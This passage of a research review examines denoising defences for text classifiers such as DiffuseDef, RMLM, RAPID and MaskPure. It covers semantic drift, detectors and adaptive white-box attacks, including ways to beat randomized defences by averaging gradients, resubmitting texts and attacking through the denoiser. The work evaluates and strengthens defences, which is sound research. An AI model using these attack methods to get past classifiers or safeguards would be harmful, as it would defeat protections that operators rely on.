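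The size of the gap also does not reliably predict how well a model resists attacks. RSMI without a diffusion layer has a smaller gap (9.72) than FreeLB++ with one (10.66), and a smaller cosine distance, yet its accuracy under TextFooler is 22 to 32 percentage points lower on the three datasets. Straight-line distances from two differently trained encoders may not share a scale, but the cosine distance partly corrects for that. The closeness of clean and attacked texts therefore does not fully explain DiffuseDef's robustness.

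In work on images, Liu and Wei found that purification can bunch altered photographs together while moving them away from the originals. They also compared whole collections of images, using a standard measure of how much two collections differ, and found that purification made the attacked images more like clean images. Each purified image was therefore more typical of clean photographs in general but less like the particular photograph it came from. A text denoiser could do the same, returning the hidden state of an ordinary news story that is different from the one submitted.

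### Reading the denoised states back as words

The words that Li and colleagues decoded from DiffuseDef's hidden states with BERT's word predictor give some idea of what denoising does to content. Their main example is the news item in which the attacker changed "Manchester United" to "Manchester Nations". In the story, the club has to make an embarrassing apology to Liverpool for an ill-advised attack that it had published on its own website. The table follows a few words as the number of denoising steps grows:

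| Steps | Attacked text: the club | Attacked text: label | Clean text: "United" in the headline | Clean text: "embarrassing" | Clean text: label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | manchester nations | World | football | embarrassing | Sports |
| 2 | manchester nations | World | the | embarrassing | Sports |
| 3 | manchester s | Sports | the | embarrassing | Sports |
| 4 | manchester s | Sports | the | embarrassing | Sports |
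| 5 | manchester united | Sports | the | a | Sports |

At five steps, the denoiser restores "united", and the paper presents this as the reason the label is right. But the label had already changed at three steps, when the club was still "manchester s". Removing the misleading word was enough to change the label, because "Liverpool" and "Anfield" still identified the topic. "United" is also an easy guess after "Manchester", so a denoiser might well have produced it even if the original story had been about Manchester City.

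The clean text loses content over the same steps. After five steps, the decoded version omits that the club was forced to apologise, that the apology was embarrassing and that the attack was ill-advised. "The" or "a" replaces most of the missing words. The attacked text loses "embarrassing" at the same step that restores "united". Li and colleagues call this abstraction and note that the topic words survive, so the label stays correct.

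Some of these losses may come from the decoding rather than the denoising. The word predictor comes from the original BERT, but the hidden states come from an encoder that was later fine-tuned to classify news. For zero steps, the paper shows the original text instead of its decoded version, so words missing after one step, such as "forced", might have been missing without any denoising. The loss of "embarrassing" is better evidence of an effect from denoising, because the decoder recovered the word after four steps but not after five.

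A second example separates the effect of noise from the effect of denoising. Li and colleagues took a headline about IBM chips that repair themselves, added a known number of noise steps, and then removed the same number. With up to four steps, the decoded text was identical to the original. With eight, the noise erased both "IBM" and "chips", and denoising restored only "IBM". With ten, the noise erased "IBM" but left "chips", and denoising restored "IBM" but lost "chips". Either word is enough to mark the item as technology. Both texts are hand-picked, so they show that such losses happen but not how often.

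### How denoising loses, replaces and reverses content

The mildest kind of drift is loss of detail, as with the "embarrassing" apology. The denoised state still describes the same event, but more vaguely. A classifier that sorts news by topic can tolerate a lot of this vagueness.

A denoiser can also replace a rare but correct word with a common one. After one step, "United" in the clean headline decodes as "football", which names the sport but not the club. A denoiser trained on squared error tends to do this because it returns an average in which common clean states carry more weight. Suppose a hidden state fits a story about Crewe Alexandra, a small club, ten times as well as one about Manchester United, but the training texts mention United a hundred times as often. The weights are then 10 to 100, so the denoised state lies 91% of the way from Crewe to United. This minimises the average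 squared error across texts but gives the wrong result when the story is about Crewe.

Reversal is the most serious kind of meaning change, because a single word can turn a statement into its opposite. In the clearest published example, Guan and colleagues' rewriter, ExplainableGuard, changed "I hate the movie" to "I love the movie" at the end of a film review. The edit very probably undid an attacker's change from "love" to "hate", though it looks like a gross error out of context and the paper doesn't print the original review. The reviewer calls the film sad and touching, complains that the unbelievable ending "kind of ruined it", and then writes, "But, except for that, I hate the movie", where "except" only makes sense if praise follows.

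In this case the edit restored the meaning, but it relied on the risky assumption that a negative word in a positive review must be the work of an attacker. Real reviewers also write such words. A rewriter that follows the same rule would reverse the verdict of a clean review that ends "beautifully shot, superbly acted, and I hated every minute". In another of the paper's examples, the rewriter deleted "unfortunately" from the end of a sentence praising the director Sam Mendes because the word clashed with the rest. That was probably right as well, but the same deletion would remove the point of a sarcastic remark.

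Mask-and-refill defences can reverse the meaning of a statement even when nobody has attacked the text. If the mask covers "not" in "the film is not good", the rest of the sentence gives little indication of whether the missing word was "not" or "very", so the language model may fill in "very".

Word-overlap scores barely change when a rewrite reverses the meaning in this way. Guan and colleagues compared the rewritten texts with the originals using a version of BLEU that counts shared words and shared pairs of neighbouring words, where 1 is a perfect match. The average scores against the standard attack were 0.82 on SST-2, 0.89 on RTE, 0.86 on QQP and 0.62 on IMDB, which they take as signs that the rewriter preserves the content. But the review above has about 119 words, so it would score roughly 0.99 against a version in which "love" and "hate" had changed places. Guan and colleagues also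 computed BLEU only for texts on which the defence had succeeded, which leaves out the cases where the rewriter was most likely to have got the meaning wrong.

A defence can block most attacks without recovering the original content. In *The Platonic Defense*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested image encoders with hidden triggers planted during training. They found that an earlier defence, DeDe, cut the attacks' average success rate from 99% to 34%, but accuracy on the attacked images stayed at about 0.4%.

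### What short texts lose

Clean accuracy reveals drift when the drift is large enough to change the label. With RMLM, which corrupts words at random and then repairs them, Wang and colleagues measured the following for BERT:

| Dataset | Training texts | BERT alone | With RMLM | With RMLM, detector off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 120,000 | 94.4% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| IMDB | 25,000 | 92.6% | 92.3% | 92.4% |
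| SST-2 | 6,920 | 91.0% | 87.9% | 88.3% |

On SST-2, the drop in accuracy of 3.1 percentage points amounts to 57 more errors among 1,821 test sentences. RMLM's detector, which sometimes rejects clean sentences, accounts for only 0.4 points. The other 2.7 points remain when the detector is off, so they come from corrupting and repairing the text or from the changed training.

Short sentences are vulnerable because their sentiment may depend on one word, and RMLM's random corruption has a 13.5% chance of altering that word on SST-2. On IMDB the chance per word is 22.5%, but if a review contains five separate signs of the reviewer's opinion, the chance of altering all five is only about 0.06%.

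Wang and colleagues blame the lack of training data as well as the short texts, but their experiments can't separate the two because SST-2 has the shortest texts and by far the fewest. RMLM can also reduce accuracy on long texts. With a small convolutional network as the classifier, it cut clean accuracy on IMDB from 89.3% to 86.4%, a larger loss than on SST-2 (79.6% to 78.2%).

These losses understate how often the meaning changes. The figure of 57 is a net count after subtracting any sentences that RMLM newly got right, and it excludes changes in meaning that did not affect the label.

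Training the classifier on repaired texts can also hide drift. When Wang and colleagues ran texts through the repair model before passing them to an IMDB classifier that had never trained on repaired texts, clean accuracy fell from 92.6% to 89.0%. Random corruption without repair lowered it only to 91.8%. In the full method, which trains the classifier and the repair model together, accuracy returned to 92.3%. Joint training may have made the repairs more faithful, or it may equally have taught the classifier to recover the label from unfaithful repairs. Clean accuracy would look the same either way.

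### When the attack has already changed the meaning

Many adversarial texts do not mean the same thing as the clean text, although the discussion so far has assumed that they do and used the clean text as the standard of comparison. The attack on the film review changed "love" to "hate", which reversed the opinion that the classifier was supposed to identify. The standard test still keeps the old label, so a classifier that labels "I hate the movie" as unfavourable counts as fooled, even though a human reader might agree with it.

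With such examples, a denoiser scores higher on accuracy under attack when it overrides the text's meaning. The more readily it treats surprising words as attacks, the better it scores, but the more it changes the meaning of clean texts.

How often this happens depends on the attacker's limits. In Wang and colleagues' unrestricted tests on IMDB, BERT-Attack changed an average of 13% of the words against plain BERT and 64% against RMLM, while TextFooler changed 20% and 41%. Averaged over the three attacks, about a quarter of the texts that fooled RMLM had more than 80% of their words changed. A text changed that much has no settled meaning for a denoiser to recover, and the original review's label is hardly the right answer for it.

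Wang and colleagues treat the higher share of changed words as a sign of success because it means RMLM is harder to attack. That is fair, but a stronger defence also pushes an unrestricted attacker towards less valid examples. RMLM's accuracy of 32.5% under BERT-Attack may therefore understate how well it resists altered reviews that a reader would accept as equivalent to the originals.

The limits in the DiffuseDef tests exclude the worst cases but allow "Manchester Nations". They are probably least adequate on QNLI, where an attacker may change 20% of the tokens, or about nine in an average text. The answer to a question is often a single name or date, and an attack can remove it while leaving the sentence very similar overall. If the altered sentence no longer contains the answer, the correct label is "no", but the test counts that label as an error. Some of the gap between DiffuseDef's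 66.7% on QNLI under TextFooler and its 84.5% on AG News may come from such examples rather than from worse denoising.

Human judges gave TextFooler's altered film-review sentences a different label from the originals 8% of the time. Part of that disagreement was ordinary inconsistency between readings. The rest sets a ceiling on a defence's accuracy, because a classifier that judged every altered sentence exactly as people do would still be marked wrong on those sentences. A defence that scored above the ceiling would have to label at least some altered sentences differently from how people do.

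### Why a topic label hides drift

A label chosen from four topics carries at most two bits of information, and a favourable-or-unfavourable label carries at most one. Everything else in a text can change without affecting accuracy. A denoiser could replace the hidden state of every sports story with the same typical sports state, and do the same for the other three topics. Clean accuracy on AG News would stay at about 95%, and the remaining gap would be zero whenever the denoiser picked the right topic for both versions of a story. But nobody could tell from the denoised state whether a sports story was about an apology, a transfer or a broken leg.

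The headline about the striker shows which labels would reveal the loss. The table compares its topic with two questions about its content:

| Version | Topic | Does it say who received the apology? | Does it follow that a player said sorry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striker apologises to United fans after angry outburst | Sports | Yes | Yes |
| Striker apologises after angry outburst | Sports | No | Yes |
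| Manager apologises to United fans after angry outburst | Sports | Yes | No |
| Striker refuses to apologise to United fans after angry outburst | Sports | No | No |

Denoising can drop a detail, replace a word or reverse a statement without changing the topic. The question about who received the apology is the type used in QNLI, and the question about the player tests inference, as in RTE.

DiffuseDef's results on QNLI are more informative than those on AG News, and mostly reassuring about clean texts. With FreeLB++ as the base model, clean accuracy was 90.3% both with and without the full defence. With RSMI, it fell from 87.4% to 86.4%. If the diffusion layer often destroyed the details that decide whether a sentence answers a question, accuracy should have fallen further.

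This is weaker evidence than it appears, because DiffuseDef acts only after the last layer, when an encoder fine-tuned on QNLI has already compared the question with the sentence. The hidden state may contain little more than the outcome of that comparison. The diffusion layer was also trained on hidden states from the same task, so it has learned to preserve whatever separates "yes" from "no". The result doesn't show that the names, dates and negations in the sentence survive denoising, or that a diffusion layer trained on news topics would preserve them.

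Denoising attacked texts helps less on QNLI than on topic classification. Under TextFooler, a single denoised copy, with no averaging, raised accuracy by 9.5 points on AG News but by only 3.6 on QNLI (from 45.6% to 49.2%), even though Li and colleagues used 30 denoising steps on QNLI and five on AG News. This pattern is consistent with the diffusion layer restoring a text's general character better than its details, but invalid adversarial examples could also produce it.

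Semantic drift matters most in instructions, because a model has to act on all of their content. For example, a topic classifier would label "Send the report to the board but not to the press" as business with or without the word "not", so a denoiser trained on the classifier's hidden states would get little training signal to preserve that word. If the denoiser removed "not" and a language model carried out the resulting instruction, the model would send the report to the press.

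## How can a defender detect and limit semantic drift?

The simplest way to look for drift is to run clean texts through the denoiser and compare the results with the originals. Nobody has attacked these texts, so any change of meaning comes from the denoiser. The available tests compare labels, vectors or words, and each misses some kinds of change.

Suppose the denoiser drops "not" from the news headline "Polar bear DNA may not help fight obesity". A topic classifier would most likely label both versions Sci/Tech, so clean accuracy would not reveal the mistake.

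### Comparing labels

Label agreement is the share of clean texts that get the same label with and without the denoiser. It is more sensitive than clean accuracy, in which newly corrected texts cancel out newly misclassified ones. It also doesn't require knowing the correct labels, so a service can measure it on ordinary incoming texts.

Accuracy on clean text is a poor measure of how often a model's predictions stay the same after a defence is added. When DiffuseDef was added to FreeLB++, accuracy on AG News went from 95.0% to 94.8%. The two systems could agree on between 89.8% and 99.8% of texts, depending on how much their mistakes overlap. On QNLI, where accuracy was 90.3% with and without DiffuseDef, agreement could be anywhere from 80.6% to 100%. Li and colleagues report only the accuracies.

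Checking that the topics agree would still miss the lost "not". If the denoiser produces text, the defender can also run a second classifier whose answer depends on such details, such as one that judges whether the denoised headline follows from the original.

### Why similarity scores miss a lost negation

Many researchers measure changes of meaning by the cosine similarity between sentence vectors. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested nine models that produce such vectors. One example compared "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with its negation and with a paraphrase, "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity". Human raters had scored the paraphrase at 0.96 out of 1. These are the results for three of the models:

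| Model | Similarity to the paraphrase | Similarity to the negation |
|---|---|---|
| gte-base-en-v1.5 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| e5-base-v2 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| multilingual-e5 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so removing a "not" gives the same score as adding one. In all nine models, the negation scored at least as high as the paraphrase, so no threshold could accept the paraphrase and reject the negation. With the first model, a threshold of 0.84 would accept the negation and reject the paraphrase.

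Cao found the same problem beyond the headline by repeating the comparison on a standard collection of sentence pairs. Among pairs that people rated as nearly equivalent (0.8 or more), the models placed a sentence closer to its own negation than to its partner about 23% of the time. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026), an audit of cosine thresholds in AI agent systems, names the same problem in its title.

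Similarity is also a poor check on single words. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) found that cosine thresholds do not reliably exclude substitutes that change the meaning. They also masked words in news items and examined BERT's 30 likeliest replacements for each. On average, only 0.44 of the 30 were WordNet synonyms, and most of those were synonyms for a different sense of the word. About one list in 17 contained an antonym. WordNet is a strict standard, but the result suggests that when a mask-filler fails to recover the original word, it seldom finds a synonym instead.

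Cao's remedy is to give more weight to the dimensions that register negation. For each dimension k, Cao calculates how much it adds to the similarity between a text and its paraphrase, subtracts what it adds to the similarity between the text and its negation, and averages the difference over many examples. Calling this average v_k, the weight is

w_k = e^(a·v_k) / Σ e^(a·v_i), summed over all dimensions i

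where a sets how strongly the weights favour negation. Cao reports a significant improvement without retraining the models. A defender could build similar weights for names or numbers, but only for kinds of change that they think of in advance.

### Reading the result

Decoding a hidden state into words can reveal a missing "not", but the decoder makes its own mistakes, and a single decoding depends partly on chance. In Li and colleagues' example about self-repairing IBM chips, "IBM" was missing after seven steps of noise and seven of denoising, but present after nine of each. A better test would use the same decoder on many texts before and after denoising, and count the names, numbers and negations that appear in the first decoding but not the second. Even this can miss drift, because BERT's word predictor may fill in a likely word that the hidden state no longer contains.

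A human or a language model can judge almost any change of meaning if they see the original. The headline without "not" is fluent and plausible, so a judge who read it alone would pass it. It is more useful to ask whether one version could be true while the other is false. Guan and colleagues publish the attacked text, the cleaned text and the explanation for each repair, but not the original. In one case their rewriter corrected "gurl" to "girl" and explained the misspelling as a probable attempt to evade child-safety filters. Without the original, a reader can't tell whether an attacker or the reviewer misspelt the word.

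Judging every text carefully is too slow. A defender could check label agreement on all texts and have judges compare the original and denoised versions of a random sample, along with any texts whose label changed.

### Rejecting texts whose repairs disagree

A defender can also limit drift by treating suspicious texts differently. RMLM's detector flags a text as adversarial if the classifier gives its two repaired versions different labels. On its own, this rule also flags many clean texts, particularly short ones whose label depends on one word.

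Wang and colleagues therefore apply the rule only when the classifier is confident about both versions. They measure its uncertainty by the entropy of its probabilities:

S = −Σ p(label)·log p(label)

Entropy is zero when one label has all the probability and highest when all labels are equally likely. The threshold τ is the average entropy of the classifier's predictions on training texts that the simple rule wrongly flagged. If the prediction for either version has an entropy of τ or more, RMLM skips the check and returns the label predicted with more confidence.

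Suppose τ is 0.5, and the classifier labels one repaired version of a review favourable with 95% confidence and the other unfavourable with 93%. Their entropies are 0.20 and 0.25, so RMLM flags the review. If the second version were unfavourable with only 60% confidence, its entropy would be 0.67, and RMLM would return "favourable". The reasoning is that a clean but ambiguous text can easily change label when the classifier is unsure, so confident but opposite answers are more suspicious.

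According to Wang and colleagues, the threshold cut the share of clean texts wrongly flagged from 2.0% to 0.1% on IMDB and from 6.7% to 0.3% on SST-2. They derived these rates from the loss in clean accuracy, which leaves out flagged texts that the classifier would have got wrong anyway. Their direct count on SST-2 gives higher rates and shows what the threshold costs:

| SST-2, BERT | Without threshold | With threshold |
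|---|---|---|
| Clean texts wrongly flagged | 11.9% | 2.9% |
| Attacked texts caught | 29.8% | 5.9% |

With the threshold, the detector misses about 16 of every 17 attacked texts. It still raised accuracy under TextFooler on SST-2 from 44.9% to 52.6%, possibly because a flagged query forces the attacker to look for another substitute word. But it does nothing about drift in the texts it lets through, because RMLM has already repaired them.

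### Repairing only what the detector flags

*The Best Defense is Attack* (Yang and Li, 2024) describes RAPID, a defence that changes a text only if its detector flags it. The detector shares a network with the classifier. Yang and Li train both on clean texts and on texts altered by the attacks TextFooler, PWWS and BAE.

When the detector flags a text, RAPID treats the current label as wrong and uses PWWS to attack the text, replacing words until the label changes. RAPID makes three such repairs and returns the label of the one whose hidden state is, on average, most similar to those of the other two. In Yang and Li's illustration, an attacker has changed "exploration" to "investigation" in "This is the most intriguing exploration of alienation". RAPID restores the label by changing "intriguing" to "interesting" but leaves "investigation" in place.

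With BERT, RAPID gave the right label to between 92% and over 99% of the attacked texts that its detector had correctly identified. The detector caught between 57.6% and 97.3% of attacked texts, depending on the dataset and attack, and did worst on AG News under BAE. Against CLARE, an attack absent from its training, it caught 60% to 65%.

The repair rate is less impressive on datasets with two labels. If the detector is right that an attack has made the label wrong, any change of label must be correct, so the rate of over 99% on Amazon reviews shows little more than PWWS's ability to change a label. The results on Yahoo questions are better evidence, because that dataset has ten labels and RAPID still restored the correct one 92% to 96% of the time.

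The published figures are also not entirely consistent. On AG News, the BAE attack lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 74.8%. Detecting 57.6% of the successful attacks and repairing 96% of those should bring accuracy back to about 86%, but Yang and Li report 93.6% and don't explain the difference.

When RAPID's detector raises a false alarm on a clean text that the classifier labelled correctly, the repair is designed to change that correct label. Yang and Li put the false alarm rate at about 2%. If attackers have altered one text in 1,000, then 10,000 texts include ten attacked ones, and RAPID wrongly tries to repair about 200 clean ones. Most texts don't drift, but nearly all the texts RAPID tries to repair are clean.

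RAPID's repairs introduce changes of their own, and Yang and Li acknowledge that these could make it unsafe for tasks such as translation. When they asked ChatGPT-3.5 whether repaired texts read naturally, it labelled 68% to 82% of them unnatural. This measures fluency rather than meaning, and they give no comparison figure for clean texts. Repair is also slow, taking about 0.6 seconds per text on SST-2 and 1.3 seconds on AG News, compared with less than 0.01 seconds to classify a clean text.

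### Could a better detector decide what to denoise?

Tuck and Verma (2026), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, describe a newer detector, published at the AAAI conference, that makes no repairs. GPS uses gradients to find the 20 words that most influence the classifier and masks them one at a time. For each word k, it measures how far the sentence vector e moves:

s_k = 1 − cos(e, e_k)

where e_k is the vector of the text with word k masked. A small recurrent network, which processes the words in order, then uses these shifts and the words' importance to decide whether someone has attacked the text. The shift averaged 0.028 for attacked texts and 0.014 for clean ones.

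Tuck and Verma tested GPS on two models, three datasets and three attacks. Its accuracy averaged 88.5% and ranged from 75.5% to 96.8%. They say it achieves over 85%, but five of the 18 results are lower, all of them under BERT-Attack. A version of GPS trained only on DeepWordBug, which misspells words, had an F1 score of 0.943 on that attack, 0.875 on TextFooler and 0.649 on BERT-Attack.

Half of the test texts were adversarial, a far higher share than most services would receive. If GPS misclassified 11.5% of both clean and attacked texts, and attackers had altered ten texts out of 10,000, GPS would catch about nine of the ten and wrongly flag about 1,150 clean texts. Denoising only the flagged texts would still protect nearly 90% of clean texts from any drift. However, the classifier would receive about one in nine attacked texts unrepaired, in addition to any that the denoiser fails to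 fix.

GPS could also help a denoiser change fewer words. On Yelp reviews where the attacker had changed up to six words, its 20 top-ranked words included more than 80% of the changed ones. A defence could mask and refill only these 20 words, though Tuck and Verma did not test this. GPS needs labelled examples of attacks for training and access to the classifier's gradients. Masking 20 words also takes 20 extra passes through the network, but masking five gave over 98% of the performance of masking 50.

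### Training the classifier with the denoiser

Another remedy is to train the classifier on denoised texts, as RMLM does by training it together with the repair model. Wang and colleagues' results on IMDB show how much this matters:

| Version | Clean accuracy | PWWS | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 92.6% | 6.7% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Repair model added, no joint training | 89.0% | 15.8% | 36.9% | 2.9% |
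| Full RMLM, with joint training | 92.3% | 47.6% | 54.7% | 32.5% |
| Jointly trained classifier, repair switched off | 92.6% | 38.3% | 33.6% | 33.8% |

Joint training recovers 3.3 of the 3.6 percentage points that the untrained pairing lost. Researchers could test whether the repairs themselves improved by running the original classifier on the jointly trained model's repairs. If accuracy stayed near 89%, the repairs would be no more faithful than before.

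A defender could also avoid drift by not repairing the text at all, as in the last row of the table. After joint training, the classifier resists attacks fairly well without repair. Its accuracy is 21 points lower than the full system's under TextFooler and 9 points lower under PWWS, but no lower under BERT-Attack. Much of the full system's advantage also comes from its detector. With the detector off, RMLM's accuracy was 51.6% under TextFooler, 39.1% under PWWS and only 17.7% under BERT-Attack, so repairing the text was clearly worthwhile against only one of the three attacks.

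Joint training requires access to the classifier and must be repeated whenever the classifier changes. It also did not prevent RMLM from losing about three points on SST-2. Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *AMRM-Pure*, similarly fine-tune an image purifier with a classification loss to strengthen what they call semantic consistency. A classification loss directly rewards a denoiser for preserving the label, but not details that the label doesn't depend on.

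### Do fewer steps and averaged copies prevent drift?

DiffuseDef limits drift by using only five denoising steps. One step would probably cause less drift and, with ten copies, protect about as well on average. But the "Manchester Nations" story got the right label only at the third step, so some attacked texts need more than one. Li and colleagues do not report clean accuracy for different numbers of steps.

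Their argument that averaging prevents changes of meaning rests on DiffuseDef's accuracy on clean texts. Alotaibi and Ahmed, in their June 2026 survey, still treat DiffuseDef as the main baseline for new diffusion-based attacks on text, so it matters whether this argument holds. The table shows clean accuracy before and after adding DiffuseDef:

| Base model | AG News | IMDB | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
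| BERT with FreeLB++ | 95.0% → 94.8% | 94.3% → 94.4% | 90.3% → 90.3% |
| BERT with RSMI | 94.3% → 93.8% | 90.9% → 90.2% | 87.4% → 86.4% |
| RoBERTa with FreeLB++ | 95.4% → 95.3% | 95.3% → 95.0% | 92.8% → 92.7% |
| RoBERTa with RSMI | 93.1% → 92.9% | 92.7% → 92.4% | 89.3% → 88.8% |

Accuracy on clean texts fell in ten of the twelve comparisons, but never by more than one point. This is good evidence that the complete system seldom destroys the information needed for the label. The results don't show whether averaging is the reason, because the experiment that removed it measured only accuracy under attack. The classifier might do just as well on clean texts with a single denoised copy of each.

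Averaging can remove only the part of the drift that differs between copies. Suppose the denoiser turns a clean hidden state h into h + b + r, where b is a shift shared by all copies and r is a random shift that averages to zero. For the average of k copies, the expected squared distance from h is

‖b‖² + (1/k)·(average of ‖r‖²)

If b has length 3 and r typically has length 4, a single copy lies about 5 away from the clean state. The average of ten copies lies about 3.3 away, and no number of copies brings the distance below 3. DiffuseDef's copies all start from nearly the same hidden state and go through the same diffusion layer, so any tendency to replace unusual content with typical content would be part of b. Li and colleagues' decoded examples fit this, since the clean story loses the word "embarrassing" even though the decoded states were averaged.

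Averaging should help more when copies lose different words, as in mask-and-refill. Suppose a defence masks each word with a probability of 30%, and the language model fails to restore a masked "not" 80% of the time. A single copy then loses the negation 24% of the time. If each copy's label depends only on that word, a majority vote over ten copies gives the wrong label only 1.6% of the time. This fits Li, Song and Qiu's finding that averaging ten refilled copies restored the clean accuracy lost with a single copy.

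Researchers could find out whether most of DiffuseDef's drift comes from a shift shared by all copies by comparing one copy with ten on clean texts, measuring label agreement and distance from the original hidden state. If both measures barely improved with ten copies, most of the drift would be shared, and adding more copies would require more computation without making the representation more faithful.

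## Does the robustness survive an attacker who knows the defence?

Most of the results so far come from TextFooler, BERT-Attack, TextBugger and PWWS, which all predate the denoising defences they now test. These attacks query the defended model as if it were an ordinary classifier. They treat every confidence score as reliable, even when the defence randomises it, and do not try to mislead the denoiser. A defence can therefore do well because the attacker's assumptions are wrong. An adaptive attack corrects those assumptions, because its designer knows how the defence works.

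*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) recommends that adaptive attacks make up most of an evaluation, and treats attacks that ignore the defence as a sanity check for the appendix. Papers on text defences mostly do the opposite. In 2023 Gupta and colleagues noted that there was still no established protocol for testing the robustness of text classifiers. The limits in the 2021 benchmark cover how much an attacker may change and how often they may query the model, but not what they know.

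### What a fair test requires

The attack has to target the whole system, so in a white-box test the gradients must pass through the denoiser as well as the classifier. Gradients for the classifier alone show how to fool it only when the denoiser is absent.

The attack also has to account for randomness in the defence. If the gradients change at random from one call to the next, an attack that improves a text step by step makes little progress, and repeating the failed attack many times provides little evidence that the defence is robust. The 2020 guidance is to average the gradients over several queries before each step. An attacker without gradients can average the scores instead. On images, *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) found that averaging the scores weakened a defence that adds noise to hidden features, even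 with the same total number of queries, but the defence still helped.

An attacker may be able to beat a random defence without searching, just by submitting the same text repeatedly. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) consider this attack in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*. A random defence that labels a text correctly 95% of the time has a 36% chance of labelling it correctly 20 times in a row. If the defence used the same random numbers every time, it would always give that text the same label, so resubmitting it would not help. On small photographs, Lucas and colleagues found that repeated attempts weakened even a defence that took a majority vote over 100 noisy copies.

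Standard text attacks only partly test for this. They count a single wrong label as a success, but they normally submit each version of a text only once. A fair test would submit the most promising versions many times and report how often the defence fails.

Testing defences that hide their scores, as MaskPure does in its strongest version, requires attacks that use only the predicted labels. Gietz and Kalita, who developed MaskPure, conclude that researchers need better attacks against majority voting. An adaptive attack should obey the same limits on changes of meaning as any other attack, or it may succeed by destroying the text's meaning.

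### DiffuseDef under white-box attacks

Li and colleagues tested DiffuseDef with two white-box attacks. T-PGD adapts a gradient-based attack from image research to text, and SemAttack uses gradients to look for damaging changes to the word vectors. These are the accuracies under attack for BERT:

| Model | AG News, T-PGD | AG News, SemAttack | IMDB, T-PGD | IMDB, SemAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
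| Plain BERT | 8.8% | 41.5% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| FreeLB++ | 19.6% | 58.2% | 15.5% | 3.4% |
| FreeLB++ with DiffuseDef | 59.4% | 68.1% | 50.3% | 28.2% |
| RSMI | 79.6% | – | 43.3% | – |
| RSMI with DiffuseDef | 81.7% | – | 48.4% | – |

DiffuseDef improves on FreeLB++ in all four tests, by 10 to 40 percentage points, but accuracy is still much lower than under black-box attacks. On IMDB, FreeLB++ with DiffuseDef classified 82.1% of reviews correctly under TextFooler, but only 28.2% under SemAttack.

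It is unclear whether the attacks accounted for the diffusion layer and its randomness, because the paper's main text doesn't specify whether the gradients passed through all five denoising steps or whether the attacks averaged them over the random noise.

Li and colleagues appear to have used both attacks more or less as published. They left RSMI out of the SemAttack test because SemAttack bypasses a layer whose gradients RSMI needs. An attack tailored to RSMI would have had to solve that problem.

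Some of the white-box attacks also did worse than a black-box one, although an attacker with gradients can do everything an attacker without them can. On AG News, RSMI's accuracy was 79.6% under T-PGD but only 52.6% under TextFooler. T-PGD works well against plain BERT, so the most likely explanation is that RSMI's noise made the model's gradients unreliable. If so, the figures of 79.6% and 81.7% show that T-PGD failed, not that the models are robust. SemAttack was also weaker than TextFooler against plain BERT on AG News, where accuracy was 41.5% under SemAttack and 10.2% under TextFooler. Noise can't explain that result, because plain BERT has no defence. SemAttack may be a weak test on that dataset.

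A proper white-box test of DiffuseDef should be practical. Gradients can pass through every step between the encoder and the classifier head, and five passes through one layer take little memory. Averaging ten copies should also make the gradients steadier. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their work could lead to attacks designed for DiffuseDef.

### RMLM's designers attack their own defence

Wang and colleagues built an adaptive attack on their defence, RMLM. They extended PWWS to target the repair model, which may "correct" an odd token into a word that changes the meaning of the text. The table shows the results with BERT, using arrows to compare ordinary PWWS with the adaptive attack, both against RMLM.

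| Dataset | Plain BERT, PWWS | RMLM, PWWS → adaptive | Queries | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 6.7% | 50.4% → 33.4% | 1,616 → 2,279 | 44.8% → 84.2% |
| AG News | 45.1% | 76.3% → 46.4% | 257 → 380 | 42.5% → 63.4% |
| SST-2 | 23.0% | 44.1% → 18.7% | 114 → 161 | 27.6% → 51.8% |

On AG News, RMLM under the adaptive attack did barely better than plain BERT under ordinary PWWS, and on SST-2 it did worse. On IMDB it kept most of its advantage, but with a small convolutional network in place of BERT, accuracy there fell from 32.5% to 7.5%. The comparisons with plain BERT are somewhat unfair to RMLM, since plain BERT might also do worse under the adaptive attack, and Wang and colleagues report no result for that case.

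The adaptive attack targeted the most protective version of RMLM, in which the detector checks every text regardless of the classifier's confidence. This version classifies only 81.6% of clean SST-2 sentences correctly, compared with 87.9% for the standard version. The standard version did worse under ordinary PWWS, so it would probably have done worse under the adaptive attack too.

The attacker again had no limit on changes or queries, which makes the results harder to interpret. Many of the successful attacks on IMDB may have changed too many words to be valid adversarial texts. This attack would probably succeed much less often under the 2021 benchmark's limit of changing 10% of the words.

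But this was only one attack, designed by the people who built the defence, and somebody else might find a better one. Wang and colleagues say the attack was not completely successful but still exposes potential weaknesses. The drop of 17 to 30 points is good evidence that testing with ordinary PWWS overstates RMLM's robustness, though by how much is uncertain.

### The other text denoisers remain untested

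In their June 2026 survey, Alotaibi and Ahmed found no published adaptive attack that had broken DiffuseDef or MaskPure. They call these defences "unaudited in the sense that matters most", because nobody has checked whether the gains survive an attacker who knows the mechanism and computes gradients through it. The survey does not cover RMLM, so Wang and colleagues' test does not contradict it. No adaptive test of DiffuseDef or MaskPure seems to have appeared between the survey and early December 2026.

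This finding is weak evidence that DiffuseDef and MaskPure are robust, because few people, if any, appear to have seriously tried to break them. Alotaibi and Ahmed think the attacks that worked on image purifiers would be straightforward to carry over. That is plausible for DiffuseDef, which works on vectors as image purifiers do. Attacking MaskPure would take more work, because it picks whole words, which interrupts the gradients.

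### What happened to image purifiers

The image purifier DiffPure proved less robust than first reported when tested with a stronger attack. Its reported accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 photographs was 71.29% when the attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 levels out of 255. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, reduced this to 44.53% by using exact gradients and a better-chosen step size. When the limit applied to the overall size of the change instead, accuracy fell only from 80.60% to 75.59%.

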